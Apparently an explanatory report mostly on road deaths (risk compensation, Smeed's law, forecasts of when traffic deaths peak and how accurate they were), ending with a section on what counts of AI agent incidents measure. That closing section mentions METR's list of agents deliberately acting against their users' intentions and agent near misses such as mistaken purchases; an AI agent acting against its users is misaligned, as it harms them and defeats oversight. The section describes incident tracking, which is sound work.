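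Learning also requires that people can notice the danger in time. In *A Failure of Intelligence*, Dyson (2006) recalls working under Smeed at the Royal Air Force's Bomber Command during the Second World War. Dyson found that experienced crews were no more likely to survive a mission than new ones, because the main form of German attack gave them no chance to escape or defend themselves. Road users are better able to learn because a near miss at a crossing is a warning they can act on.

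### From walking to driving

People who switch from walking to driving can no longer be run over while they are in the car. Kopits and Cropper examined this shift in 32 rich countries between 1963 and 2002. They compared each country with itself over time, so that lasting differences between countries would not distort the results. They counted cyclists as pedestrians and analysed pedestrian deaths separately from those of vehicle occupants.

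Between 1970 and 1999, total road deaths in these countries fell by 35 per cent on average, while the distance driven grew to about three and a half times its 1970 level. Pedestrian and cyclist deaths fell by over 60 per cent, but vehicle occupant deaths fell by only 21 per cent. In Spain, pedestrian deaths fell by 43 per cent while occupant deaths rose by 29 per cent.

Of every 100 people who died on the roads in 1970, about 37 were pedestrians or cyclists and 63 were vehicle occupants. Applying the average change for each group gives about 15 and 50 deaths in 1999. Pedestrians and cyclists therefore account for roughly 22 of the 35 fewer deaths.

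The same split appears with rising incomes. Above an income of about $13,000 per person in 1996 prices, pedestrian deaths per person fell as countries grew richer, but occupant deaths per person had no statistically significant relationship with income.

The shift from walking to driving explains much less of the fall in deaths per vehicle-kilometre. Eliminating every pedestrian and cyclist death would have cut the 1970 rate by only 37 per cent, but the rate fell by about 80 per cent. Motor vehicle users also became much safer. Some had moved from motorcycles to cars, but Kopits and Cropper found that the share of two-wheelers among motor vehicles had no clear effect on occupants' death rate.

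### Cars, roads, laws and doctors

Engineering and law can make crashes rarer, and better cars and medical care can make them less deadly. Road design has an especially large effect. According to Evans, US deaths per unit of distance were more than nine times as high on one class of rural main road as on urban interstates. Speeds and drivers differ between these roads, but the cars are much the same.

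Kopits and Cropper estimated the effects of several influences together. This table gives the change in deaths per vehicle-kilometre, in per cent, that goes with a one per cent increase in each:

| Influence | Vehicle occupants | Pedestrians and cyclists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of driving-age people aged 15 to 24 | +0.61 | +0.76 |
| Share of driving-age people aged 65 or over | No clear effect | +0.72 |
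| Deaths from liver cirrhosis, a proxy for alcohol abuse | +0.10 | +0.23 |
| Doctors per person | −0.30 | No clear effect |
| Number of vehicles, 1965 | +0.35 | No clear effect |
| Number of vehicles, 1995 | No clear effect | −0.63 |
| Length of roads, 1965 | −0.35 | −0.65 |
| Length of roads, 1995 | No clear effect | No clear effect |

The positive figure for vehicles in 1965 matches the crowding model's prediction for occupants. By 1995 the effect had disappeared, perhaps because newer cars protected people better. More vehicles went with fewer pedestrian deaths per kilometre driven, which fits the move from walking to driving.

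The share of young people in the population fell by 20 to 40 per cent in many countries, and Kopits and Cropper calculate that this could explain nearly 30 per cent of the improvement for occupants. That figure applies to countries where the fall was near 40 per cent. Where it was 20 per cent, their estimates imply that it explains only about 10 to 14 per cent of the improvement. Lower alcohol abuse reduced occupants' death rate by less than 6 per cent in most countries.

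Kopits and Cropper estimate that, with everything else held equal, occupants' deaths per vehicle-kilometre fell by about 4 per cent a year. Over 29 years that compounds to 69 per cent, nearly as much as the total fall of 76 per cent. This makes it hard to accept their conclusion that occupants became safer mainly because of less alcohol abuse, better medical care and fewer young drivers.

A large part of that yearly decline could come from engineering and law. The model doesn't directly measure how safe cars were, and Kopits and Cropper left out seat belts because including them would have drastically reduced the sample. The decline could also reflect learning by road users, and we can't separate these explanations with the data.

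### Risk compensation and homeostasis

Commercial Motor's *John Adams* (1987) describes two imaginary vehicles that Evans devised: one built like a tank with a padded dashboard, and a flimsy one with a sharp spike sticking out of the steering column. Safety experts could not agree which would be more likely to kill its driver, because anyone facing a spike would presumably drive very carefully.

Risk compensation is the tendency of people to take more risk when they feel safer, which offsets part of a safety gain. In Hedlund's words, we "use up" the additional safety. Evans measures the effect with a feedback factor, f:

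**actual change in safety = (1 + f) × change expected if nobody alters their behaviour**

If f is 0, a safety measure works as engineers expect. If f is −1, road users cancel the whole gain, and below −1 the measure makes safety worse.

Evans and a colleague, Herman, tested how a car's acceleration affected drivers who were waiting to cross in front of an oncoming car. Better acceleration gave them an extra half-second of safety margin, but they accepted gaps 0.37 seconds shorter. They used up 74 per cent of the gain, so f was −0.74.

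Other changes produced very different responses:

- In Munich, researchers randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with or without anti-lock brakes. The brakes made no overall difference to the number of crashes, although crashes seem to have become less severe.
- In Finland, researchers compared 548 km of highway with new reflector posts and 586 km without them. Drivers went faster in the dark where there were posts, and the accident rate did not fall.
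- Cars hit pedestrians about twice as often, relative to the number crossing, at 400 painted crosswalks as at 400 unpainted ones. Evans suspects that the paint gave pedestrians a false sense of security.
- After seat-belt laws, deaths fell by about as much as engineers expected. Evans puts f between −0.1 and 0.2.

Evans finds from such results that drivers respond most to changes they can feel while driving, such as better brakes or tyres. They respond little to devices that matter only in a crash, and not at all to hidden changes, such as beams inside the doors.

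The psychologist Gerald Wilde argued in *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis* (1982) that the accident rate ultimately depends on one factor, the level of risk that a population is willing to accept. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011) compares this target level to the setting on a thermostat. In Wilde's theory, people take more risk when they perceive less than their target, and they become more careful when accidents around them increase. Better brakes would therefore change the accident rate only until drivers adjusted.

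Under risk homeostasis, accidents per kilometre can fall while accidents per hour of driving and per person stay the same. The encyclopaedia gives the example of an imaginary cigarette that is half as deadly. Smokers respond by smoking twice as many, so each smoker's risk does not change.

Sweden's switch from driving on the left to the right is some of the best evidence for such a feedback loop. Serious accidents dropped sharply at first, then returned to their earlier trend as people discovered that the roads were less dangerous than they had feared. In *Risk homeostasis theory and its promise for improved safety*, Wilde also found that road deaths per person rose and fell with the economy in seven countries. He interprets this as people accepting more risk when driving brings larger rewards. A simpler possibility is that people drive less in a recession.

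Long-run death rates are hard to reconcile with a fixed target level of risk. American road deaths per unit of distance were more than ten times as high in 1921 as in 1988, according to Evans. Deaths per hour of driving could have stayed constant only if average speeds had risen more than tenfold. In OECD countries, road deaths per 100,000 people fell from 24 in 1970 to 12 in 2000. Wilde could reply that people had lowered their target, but then no death rate could contradict his theory unless someone measured the target separately.

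Dyson attributes a similar view to Smeed, that people drive recklessly until deaths reach the maximum they can tolerate, and then drive more carefully. Smeed was equally fatalistic about congestion. He said traffic in central London would always average nine miles per hour, the slowest speed people would put up with, because any improvement would attract more cars.

Smeed's own writing is more cautious than Dyson's account. In a 1949 passage that Evans quotes, Smeed accepted that better roads tempt motorists to drive faster, but saw no reason why this should always exactly cancel the benefit. He recommended choosing the measures that lead to fewer accidents. In the 1970s he admitted that he did not know why the law held, which also fits poorly with Dyson's account. He may have changed his mind more than once, or Dyson may have remembered a passing remark as a settled view.

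Tolerance of road deaths would not explain the formula in any case. Under Smeed's law, deaths per person rise with vehicle ownership, so people would have to become more tolerant as they acquired cars, by just enough to match the formula.

### Adams's case against safer cars

Adams argues that safer vehicles explain little of the decline. He writes that countries with few cars have at least as many deaths per vehicle as there were in the days of the Model T, even though their imported cars contain a century of safety technology. If death rates in those countries remain high despite modern cars, it seems doubtful that better cars lowered the rates in Britain or the United States. Gaudry and Fridstrøm report that Adams inferred from his comparison of countries in 1980 that drivers must have returned to the level of risk they had chosen before.

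But modern cars are only one of many differences between a poor country today and a rich one. Most people killed on the roads in developing countries are pedestrians, and seat belts and stronger doors don't protect them. Where cars are few and most people walk, each car also passes more pedestrians. In Kopits and Cropper's model, pedestrian deaths per kilometre driven depend on how much people walk, so a country could import the safest cars and still have a high death rate.

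Roads and medical care also differ. The ninefold gap between two types of American road shows that a dangerous road could easily hide the benefit of a safer car. Kopits and Cropper's estimate implies that a country with a tenth as many doctors per person would have about twice as many occupant deaths per vehicle-kilometre. This extrapolates well beyond the estimate's data, which come from rich countries, so it gives only a sense of scale.

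Deaths per vehicle also exaggerate the danger in countries with few vehicles, such as Kenya. Adams's comparison does show that modern cars alone do not produce a low death rate. To show that they make no difference, he would need evidence that Model Ts on the same roads today would kill no more people.

His claim that the effect of seat-belt and drink-driving laws is statistically undetectable has a similar problem. British deaths per vehicle-kilometre were already falling by about 5 per cent a year, so a law that produced a one-off further cut of 5 per cent would look like one unusually good year. An effect of that size would be easy to miss but would still save many lives.

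### Safety in numbers

Pedestrians and cyclists seem to be safer where there are more of them. Peter Jacobsen popularised this finding as "safety in numbers" in 2003, after comparing levels of walking and cycling with collision rates in several countries. In Oakland, California, Geyer and colleagues found that places with twice as many pedestrians had 52 per cent more collisions (an elasticity of 0.6), so each pedestrian's risk was 24 per cent lower. Miranda-Moreno and colleagues found that junctions with traffic lights had 4.4 per cent more injuries when they had 10 per cent more cyclists (an elasticity of about 0.45).

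Jacobsen's explanation is that drivers who often meet cyclists learn to look out for them. But the causation could also run the other way, because people are more willing to cycle where it is safe. The number of morning cyclists on one Canberra avenue rose from 40 to 121 within a year, after the city completed a cycle lane. If the lane also reduced collisions, a comparison of streets would show more cyclists and less danger there, even if the cyclists did not protect one another. Simulations by Thompson and colleagues suggest that the effect can also arise just from cyclists riding close together.

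The pattern has exceptions. London hospitals treated twice as many seriously injured cyclists in 2008 as in 2002, while the number of cyclists grew by 84 per cent. That is an elasticity of about 1.1, so serious injuries per cyclist rose slightly.

Brüde and Larsson found that a pedestrian's or cyclist's risk at junctions falls as more people walk or cycle but rises with the number of motor vehicles. This safety in numbers doesn't seem to extend to cars, so studies of cyclists are not good evidence for Smeed's law.

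### Use, time and deliberate action

Of the causes that depend most directly on the amount of traffic, some raise deaths per vehicle and others lower them. More cars mean more collisions between cars, but also fewer people on foot. Drivers may learn from meeting more traffic, and if Wilde is right, they become more careful when they see more accidents.

Other causes depend mainly on the passage of time. The share of young drivers falls as a population ages, however much people drive. It also takes years for old cars to be scrapped and for new habits to spread.

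Motorways, drink-driving laws and hospitals require somebody to act. A summary of Kopits and Cropper's work published by Resources for the Future, an American research institute, describes reductions in alcohol abuse and improvements in medical services as clearly the result of decisions about resources. Such decisions depend partly on traffic, since a country with more cars has more reason to build motorways, but they may still come late or not at all.

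In Australia, deaths per vehicle kept falling quickly in the 1990s while vehicle ownership grew slowly, which suggests that growth in traffic was no longer the main cause by then. Time and deliberate action must have produced most of the decade's decline.

The distinction matters most when use grows quickly, because a decline that depends on time doesn't speed up when growth does. Suppose deaths per kilometre fall by 4 per cent a year whatever happens to traffic. If traffic takes ten years to double, the rate falls by about a third and total deaths rise by 33 per cent. If traffic doubles in a single year, total deaths rise by 92 per cent.

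## Why did total road deaths peak, and could it be predicted?

Total road deaths peak when deaths per vehicle-kilometre start to fall faster than traffic grows. In most rich countries this happened in the early 1970s. Researchers disagree about whether earlier trends made the peak inevitable or whether something changed at the time, such as safety policy or the economy. In a test on six countries, predictions based on trends from before the peak were within a year of the actual date for two countries. For the other four, they were 15 or 25 years too late or showed no peak.

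Forecasts of world road deaths have a mixed record too. A 2003 forecast came within about 1 per cent of the World Health Organization's later estimate, but largely because its errors cancelled out.

### The peaks of 1970 to 1974

In 18 rich countries, yearly road deaths reached their maximum between 1970 and 1974. Gaudry and Fridstrøm list the peak years, leaving out Britain's higher wartime figures:

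| Peak year | Countries |
| --- | --- |
| 1965–66 | Great Britain, Sweden |
| 1970 | Australia, Japan, Luxembourg, Norway |
| 1971 | Denmark, Switzerland |
| 1972 | Austria, Belgium, Finland, France, Ireland, Italy, Netherlands, United States, West Germany |
| 1973 | Canada, New Zealand |
| 1974 | Israel |
| After 1974 | Portugal, East Germany, Iceland, Spain, Hungary, Greece |

Road deaths peaked in nine countries in the same quarter of 1972. The oil crisis, which began in October 1973, can't explain the peaks of 1972 and 1973, because monthly data show that they all came earlier.

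Road deaths also tended to peak later in countries that acquired cars later. Koornstra (2007), in *Prediction of traffic fatalities and prospects for mobility becoming sustainable-safe*, puts the underlying peak at about 1992 for the ten mostly central and eastern European countries that had recently joined the European Union. Once the latecomers had many cars, their deaths per unit of traffic fell faster. The annual fall was about 3.2 per cent in the United States, 5.2 per cent in north-western Europe, 6 per cent in central and eastern Europe and 7 per cent in southern Europe. Koornstra suggests that the latecomers learned from countries that had already made their roads safer.

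### Oppe's model

Siem Oppe argued in *The development of traffic and traffic safety in six developed countries* (1991) that two regular trends are enough to explain the peak. In his model, traffic follows an S-curve, growing slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it approaches a ceiling. Deaths per vehicle-kilometre fall by the same percentage every year. Total deaths are the product of the two, so they rise to a single peak and then decline.

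With V for traffic and V_max for its ceiling, the S-curve is:

**V = V_max / (1 + e^(−a(t − m)))**

Here t is the year, m is the year in which traffic reaches half its ceiling, and a is its growth rate in the early years. On this curve, traffic grows each year by the fraction a × (1 − V/V_max), which shrinks as the roads fill up. If deaths per vehicle-kilometre fall at a yearly rate r, total deaths stop rising when the two rates are equal:

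**a × (1 − V/V_max) = r**

Rearranging gives the level of traffic at the peak, and then its date:

**V/V_max = 1 − r/a**

**t = m + (1/a) × ln(a/r − 1)**

Suppose traffic initially grows by 10 per cent a year. The date of the peak then depends heavily on how fast the death rate falls:

| Yearly fall in deaths per vehicle-kilometre | Traffic at the peak, share of ceiling | Date of the peak |
| --- | --- | --- |
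| 2% | 80% | 14 years after the midpoint |
| 3% | 70% | 8 years after |
| 5% | 50% | At the midpoint |
| 6% | 40% | 4 years before |

A forecaster who expects a fall of 3 per cent a year when the true figure is 5 per cent will predict the peak about eight years too late. The forecaster may also misjudge the ceiling on traffic, which nobody knows while traffic is still growing quickly.

The model fitted all six countries fairly well. Oppe also found that the yearly increase in traffic, measured in vehicle-kilometres, was largest just after 1970 in each of them. The largest increase on an S-curve comes at the midpoint, so deaths peaked at about the same time as the yearly increase in traffic.

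*Development of road safety in some European countries and the USA* (Koornstra, 1988) took this further and argued that deaths follow the yearly increase in traffic, not its level. It compared traffic to a growing animal population, in which early deaths are most numerous while the population is growing fastest. If deaths are proportional to the yearly increase, deaths per vehicle-kilometre must be proportional to 1 − V/V_max, the share of the ceiling that traffic has yet to fill. Deaths would then approach zero as traffic reached its ceiling.

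That conclusion is hard to believe. Gaudry and Fridstrøm object that curves heading towards zero don't match the number of people still dying on rich countries' roads. They also dismiss functions of time as curve fitting, because such functions don't explain the decline. BITRE's *Road Safety* (2014), an Australian government study of 21 countries, reports that death rates fell rapidly from the 1960s and then tended to level out as seat-belt use passed 90 per cent. This is weaker evidence against Oppe than it may seem, because a rate that falls by the same percentage each year also flattens out on an ordinary graph.

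### Is a peak inevitable?

A peak is inevitable in Oppe's model only because the model assumes that traffic growth slows. Some later writers left this assumption out. The road safety researcher Hauer wrote in 2010 that the peak was the "logically necessary consequence" of constantly rising travel and constantly falling risk. In *The turning point in the number of traffic fatalities*, Brüde and Elvik (2015) counter that total deaths would never peak if, for example, traffic grew by 6 per cent a year while deaths per vehicle-kilometre fell by 5 per cent.

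If traffic grows by 6 per cent a year and deaths per unit of traffic fall by 5 per cent, total deaths rise by 0.7 per cent a year (1.06 × 0.95 = 1.007) for as long as both trends last. To keep the total steady, deaths per unit of traffic would have to fall by 5.7 per cent a year.

Brüde and Elvik also object that Oppe tested the model by fitting it to data from both before and after the peak. Any curve that fits such data reasonably well will have a peak. The fits also had systematic errors. In most countries, deaths rose faster than the fitted curve just before the peak and fell faster after it, which is what we'd expect if the trends had changed.

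### Brüde and Elvik's test

To test whether the peak was predictable, Brüde and Elvik fitted trends only to the years before it and extended them to about 2010. They used six countries with traffic data from around 1950. For each country they estimated a curve for traffic growth and one for deaths per vehicle-kilometre, then multiplied the two to predict total deaths.

In Norway, deaths per vehicle-kilometre fell by 2.8 per cent a year before 1970. Extending the early trends gave a peak of 611 deaths in 1985, but deaths actually peaked at 560 in 1970. The difference came from the death rate, which fell by 5.2 per cent a year after 1970, since traffic in 2013 was 38 per cent higher than the early trend implied. Over 43 years, a yearly fall of 5.2 per cent reduces the rate to 10 per cent of its starting level, compared with 29 per cent for a yearly fall of 2.8 per cent.

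| Country | Actual peak | Peak from earlier trends | Yearly fall in death rate before peak | Yearly fall after peak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Denmark | 1971 | 1970 | 5.8% | 5.5% |
| Sweden | 1966 | 1966 | 6.7% | 5.0% |
| Norway | 1970 | 1985 | 2.8% | 5.2% |
| Netherlands | 1972 | 1997 | 4.6% | 6.1% |
| Great Britain | 1966 | None | 4.3% | 5.3% |
| United States | 1972 | None | 1.9% | 3.3% |

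Denmark fits Oppe's account best. The peak predicted from the early trends came only a year too soon, and the small change in how fast the death rate fell each year was not statistically significant. Even in Denmark, the predicted peak was considerably lower than the actual 1,213 deaths.

Sweden's early trends predicted the exact year road deaths peaked but underestimated later deaths. They implied 134 deaths in 2012, when 286 people died.

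Brüde and Elvik conclude that the underlying trends changed in five of the six countries. The evidence that the death rate's trend changed is strong. In the Netherlands, Norway, Great Britain and the United States, the rate fell significantly faster after the peak than before. Brüde and Elvik also write that the predicted peak came much too late in three countries, but their results show this only for Norway and the Netherlands.

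The test is less decisive about the peak itself, because some of the traffic curves fitted very poorly. The British curve explained only 5 per cent of the variation in traffic growth before the peak, and the Dutch and American curves explained 9 per cent each. Oppe's S-curve might have done better, although its ceiling would have been difficult to estimate from early data.

According to Koornstra, traffic grew by an average of 3.1 per cent a year in the United States and 3.3 per cent in the European Union between 1970 and 2000. By a rough calculation, if the American death rate had continued to fall by only 1.9 per cent a year, total deaths would have risen by about 1.1 per cent a year. They declined slightly because the rate actually fell by 3.3 per cent a year. But if British traffic grew at the European average, the death rate's earlier fall of 4.3 per cent a year would have been enough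 to reduce deaths by about 1 per cent a year. So Oppe's explanation may be largely right for Great Britain and wrong for the United States.

### Policy or the economy?

Brüde and Elvik think safety policy probably contributed in a major way. In the United States, Ralph Nader published his book on dangerous cars in 1965, and a new federal road safety agency followed. Britain introduced a blood alcohol limit for drivers in 1967, and Denmark introduced speed limits during the energy crisis of 1973–74. They admit that it is difficult, if not impossible, to measure exactly how much such changes contributed.

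They advise governments not to expect a peak without active intervention. This is sensible as a precaution, but total deaths peaked in both Denmark and Sweden without the death rate starting to fall faster. In Sweden the rate began to fall more slowly, even though they describe the 1967 switch to driving on the right as an impetus for more effective safety policies.

Gaudry and Fridstrøm doubt that speed limits caused the peaks. France lowered its limits in 1973 and the United States in 1974, after deaths in both countries had peaked in 1972. They also argue that a new limit moves deaths to a lower level but doesn't reverse a rising trend. That seems right for a single law, but a series of effective measures could produce what looks like a new trend.

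Gaudry and Fridstrøm offer an economic explanation for the peak. A country's output generates traffic when firms move materials and parts to make goods and when people buy the finished goods. As rich economies shifted industrial production to poorer countries, they needed less traffic for each dollar of output. Gaudry and Fridstrøm find that traffic per dollar of output peaked in about 1970–74, and that adding this ratio to a model of road deaths in 12 countries and Quebec gave results consistent with their theory.

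An economic change shared by many countries could explain why the peaks came so close together. Separate national safety policies do not easily explain this. However, the data cover 1965 to 1999, which includes most of the peaks, so Brüde and Elvik's objection to Oppe applies here too. A convincing test would use the ratio to predict a peak that had not yet happened, for example in India or Nigeria.

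### The income curve

Another approach is to predict the peak from a country's income. Kopits and Cropper (2003), in *Traffic Fatalities and Economic Growth*, used data for 88 countries from 1963 to 1999. They split deaths per person into two parts:

**deaths/people = vehicles/people × deaths/vehicles**

As a country gets richer, vehicles per person rise and deaths per vehicle fall. Deaths per person rise if the first change is faster than the second. The two nearly balance at incomes between roughly $7,000 and $9,000 per person (in 1985 dollars, adjusted for price differences between countries), where a 1 per cent rise in income goes with about 0.8 per cent more vehicles per person and 0.9 per cent fewer deaths per vehicle. In the next income group up, the same rise goes with only about 0.2 per cent more vehicles per person and 1.1 per cent fewer deaths per vehicle, so deaths per person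 fall.

As in their 2008 study, Kopits and Cropper compared each country with itself over time, which avoids the main weakness of Smeed's comparison.

Their preferred estimate is that deaths per person peak at an income of about $8,600. Total deaths would peak somewhat later in a country with a growing population. The estimate depends on how the model treats changes over time that have nothing to do with income:

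| Time trend | Smooth curve | Line in ten segments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same for all countries, steady | $5,385 | $6,095 |
| Same for all countries, slowing | $4,825 | $6,095 |
| Separate for each region, steady | $10,784 | $8,592 |
| Separate for each region, slowing | $5,738 | $8,592 |

Kopits and Cropper prefer separate regional trends because deaths per person in many developing countries rose faster than income growth could explain, and the statistical tests support this choice. They also prefer the segmented line because it is more flexible.

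The figure of $8,592 is much less precise than it looks. The fitted line is made of straight segments, so it can peak only where two segments meet, and $6,095 and $8,592 are neighbouring meeting points. Between them the line is almost flat. With a shared, slowing trend, a 1 per cent rise in income in this range goes with a 0.11 per cent fall in deaths per person, which puts the peak at $6,095. With regional trends, it goes with a 0.07 per cent rise, which puts the peak at $8,592. Both estimates have a standard error of 0.13, so neither is distinguishable from zero.

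If income per person grows by 3.87 per cent a year, as Kopits and Cropper assumed for India, a $2,500 difference in income amounts to nine years of growth. They projected that India's deaths per person would not start to fall until 2042. That date is hard to reconcile with their own inputs, because an income of $2,900 in 2000 growing at that rate would pass the $8,600 turning point in about 2029.

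Gaudry and Fridstrøm add that total road deaths peaked at very different incomes in different countries. Of the countries they examined, only the United Kingdom peaked at around $8,600. They call that figure very low and conclude that something besides income must matter. Part of the gap between these peaks and the income curve arises because they looked at total deaths, while the curve describes deaths per person, but that doesn't explain why the incomes varied so widely between countries.

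### Scoring the 2003 forecast

Kopits and Cropper used the income curve to forecast road deaths in 156 countries up to 2020. They took income growth from the World Bank and population growth from the US Census Bureau, and assumed that the policies of 1963 to 1999 would continue. Because their data came mainly from official records, they raised the figures for developing countries by 15 per cent to include deaths up to 30 days after a crash, and by another 25 per cent for under-reporting.

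| Region | Deaths, 2000 | Forecast, 2010 | Forecast, 2020 | Change, 2000–20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World | 723,000 | 957,000 | 1,204,000 | +66% |
| Rich countries | 110,000 | 95,000 | 80,000 | −28% |
| South Asia | 135,000 | 212,000 | 330,000 | +144% |
| East Asia and Pacific | 188,000 | 278,000 | 337,000 | +80% |

Within these regions, they forecast increases of 92 per cent in China and 147 per cent in India.

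The forecast of the world total for 2020 looks accurate. It was only 1 per cent higher than the World Health Organization (WHO) estimate of 1.19 million road deaths in 2021 (*New data will help to halve road safety deaths*, 2024).

But the growth forecast was badly wrong. Kopits and Cropper expected deaths to rise by 26 per cent between 2010 and 2020. WHO found a 5 per cent fall between 2010 and 2021, as reported in ETSC's *Despite notable progress, WHO says road safety remains urgent global issue*. Koornstra estimates that about 1.2 million people died in 2000, 66 per cent more than Kopits and Cropper's figure. If that is right, deaths hardly changed in twenty years, and the forecast still reached the right level because its starting figure was low enough to offset the overestimated growth.

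The forecast total was also closer to the actual total because it left out some countries. The 156 countries it covered held about 92 per cent of the world's population. Comparing deaths per 100,000 people largely corrects for this. The forecast rate was 17.4, which was 16 per cent higher than WHO's figure of 15 for 2021.

The forecast for rich countries probably did better. About 42,000 people died on American roads in 2000. *Road deaths have declined globally since 1990 except in poorer countries* (Stobbe, 2026) gives a figure of over 43,000 for 2021. For the group's total to fall by 28 per cent, the other rich countries would have had to cut their deaths by about 45 per cent. In the European countries that Brüde and Elvik studied, deaths per vehicle-kilometre fell by 5 to 6 per cent a year after the peak. If the other rich countries matched the 5 per cent rate while their traffic grew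 by 1.5 to 2 per cent a year, their deaths would have fallen by about half.

WHO's regional figures allow only a rough check on the forecasts for India and China. In WHO's South-East Asia Region, which includes India, deaths fell by 2 per cent between 2011 and 2025 (Paul, 2026, *Global road deaths fall 21%, but South-East Asia sees just 2% decline*). Kopits and Cropper had forecast a 56 per cent rise in South Asia between 2010 and 2020. The regions aren't identical, since WHO's included Thailand and left out Pakistan, but India has by far the largest population in both. The forecast increase of 147 per cent in India now looks much too high.

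The forecast for China is harder to judge. Based on the shares of world deaths in DevelopmentAid's *road safety remains urgent global issue*, WHO's South-East Asia and Western Pacific regions together had about 630,000 deaths in 2021. Kopits and Cropper's forecasts for their two Asian regions add up to 667,000 in 2020. These levels are close, but they don't test the forecast of 92 per cent growth for China, just as the world total doesn't test the forecast of 66 per cent growth worldwide.

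The choice between police and estimated counts can also change how accurate the forecast appears. Kopits and Cropper cite research that put China's road deaths in 1994 at 42 per cent above the official number. Adding a fixed percentage for under-reporting corrects the level of deaths but does not change the growth rate. If police in developing countries had gradually recorded a larger share of deaths before 1999, the data would have overstated growth, and the forecast would have projected that error into the future.

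WHO's estimates for past years can change. Its 2023 report implies about 1.25 million deaths in 2010. WHO's *Road deaths fall by 21% globally but stronger action is needed* (July 2026) gave a 21 per cent fall between 2011 and 2025. Combined with the 1.16 million deaths a year that Paul reports, this implies about 1.47 million in 2011. Deaths are unlikely to have risen by 17 per cent in one year, so WHO has probably revised its earlier estimates upwards. If deaths fell steadily on the newer estimates, the total for 2020 was about 1.26 million, and the forecast was 5 per cent too low rather than 1 per cent too high.

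### Koornstra's forecasts and their rivals

Several other researchers forecast world road deaths in 2020. The table compares their results with WHO's estimate of 1.19 million for 2021:

| Forecast | Deaths around 2000 | Forecast for 2020 | Difference from 1.19 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WHO's *Global Burden of Disease*, 1996 | 1.39 million | 2.34 million | +97% |
| Transport Research Laboratory, 2000 | 0.75 million | 1.0–1.3 million | −16% to +9% |
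| Koornstra, 2002 | 1.2 million | 1.75 million | +47% |
| Kopits and Cropper, 2003 | 0.72 million | 1.20 million | +1% |
| Koornstra, 2007 | 1.2 million | 1.18 million | −1% |

The figures for 2000 are estimates, except WHO's, which was a forecast. The Transport Research Laboratory, a British institute, gave a range without a statistical model and did better than two of the formal models.

Koornstra's 2007 forecast was arguably the most successful. It started from a plausible number of deaths and correctly implied that the total would change little over twenty years. It also put deaths slightly higher in 2010 than in 2000 or 2020, which fits the small decline in WHO's 2023 report. But compared with WHO's newer figures, it was too low for 2010 and missed most of the later fall.

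The 2007 paper contains four scenarios for 2020, ranging from 967,000 to 1.59 million deaths. Before the outcome was known, Koornstra named the scenario that proved most accurate as the best continuation of existing trends.

The 2002 and 2007 forecasts differ mainly in how they treat time. In the earlier model, a country's income determined its deaths per vehicle, so a country that reached a given income in 2020 would have the same death rate as one that reached it in 2000. Koornstra then noticed that death rates in rich countries were falling by about 2.75 percentage points a year more than their income growth implied. The 2007 model added a yearly improvement that was larger in countries where a larger share of vehicles had at least four wheels. An extra fall of 2.75 per cent a year reduces deaths by 43 per cent over twenty years, so leaving it out can raise a forecast by about 75 per cent.

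Koornstra's forecast for the United States went much worse. It combined an S-curve for traffic with a steady fall in the death rate, modified by three repeating cycles of 36, 18 and 9 years. Koornstra admitted that nobody knew why these cycles occurred. The model fitted eighty years of data, and Koornstra predicted that deaths would "most likely" fall from about 42,000 in 2000 to 21,500 in 2030.

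According to Stobbe, American road deaths rose to over 43,000 in 2021 before falling to about 36,600 in 2025. To reach 21,500 by 2030, they would have to fall by about 10 per cent a year. Koornstra wrote that once deaths pass their peak they tend to decrease "for ever". The American increase shows that a total can rise for years after its peak, though it doesn't disprove Koornstra's claim over the very long run, since deaths remain well below their 1972 level. Brüde and Elvik also cite research that found more than one turning point in the Czech Republic, Poland and Spain.

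### What the errors teach

A small error in the estimated yearly fall in the death rate can shift the predicted peak by a decade or more, even if the forecaster has the right model. The decline in Norway's death rate sped up from 2.8 to 5.2 per cent a year, and nothing in its earlier record suggested it would. A single predicted peak year therefore implies far more certainty than the data justify, and a range based on several plausible rates of decline would be better.

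The starting count can matter as much as the growth rate. Two serious estimates of road deaths in 2000 differed by 66 per cent, which is also how much Kopits and Cropper forecast deaths would grow over the next twenty years. Forecasters should report and score the starting count and the growth rate separately.

Kopits and Cropper expected the world to have 1.47 billion vehicles in 2020, about 860 million more than in 1990. The WHO counts more than a billion vehicles added between 2011 and 2025 alone. Even allowing for differences in coverage, Kopits and Cropper seem to have greatly underestimated the growth in vehicles. Deaths per vehicle must have fallen much faster than their model implied, or annual road deaths worldwide would have been far higher than 1.19 million.

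Some of the overestimates may also reflect the forecasts' purpose. Kopits and Cropper wanted to alert governments to what would happen if they took no further action, and they listed measures that could save lives, such as separating pedestrians from traffic. If governments acted on such warnings, the forecasts could have been useful even though they overestimated deaths. To tell whether this happened, we would need to know which countries adopted new measures and how much those measures reduced deaths.

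## What do counts of AI agent incidents measure?

Counts of AI agent incidents measure how many events became public and met a particular database's rules for inclusion. They are good evidence that a kind of failure happens, but poor evidence of how often it happens. The two largest databases cover all AI, so most of their records may not involve agents. Every major source also includes events that harmed nobody, and none provides a matching figure for how much agents were used.

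*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reports that no consensus definition of "incident" had emerged by July 2025, and its own definition includes near misses. The most important public sources on agent incidents are the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, the Agent Incident Registry, and a list kept by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models.

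| Source | What a record can describe | Where records come from | Latest total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Incident Database | Harm or a near miss involving any AI | Volunteers' submissions, checked by editors | About 1,800 (November 2026) |
| OECD monitor | Harm or a hazard involving any AI | News articles, sorted by language models | About 17,600 (September 2026) |
| Agent Incident Registry | Harm, a near miss, a security flaw or a test | 17 types of public source, checked by its compilers | 487 (September 2026) |
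| METR's list | An agent's deliberate act against its user's intention | METR's own tests, companies' publications and private reports | 44 (2026) |

### The AI Incident Database

Volunteers send the AI Incident Database sources, mostly news articles, and human editors decide whether each one describes a new incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) requires a specific event and a harm that probably wouldn't have happened in much the same way without the AI system. An allegation is enough, because the editors don't investigate every claim themselves.

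A near miss can be counted only if something outside the system prevented the harm. The editors can record a case in which a bank employee stops a customer from sending money to a scammer using a cloned voice, but they usually don't record one in which a robot detects its own fault and shuts down. So they would usually not count a mistaken purchase that an agent avoided by asking for confirmation.

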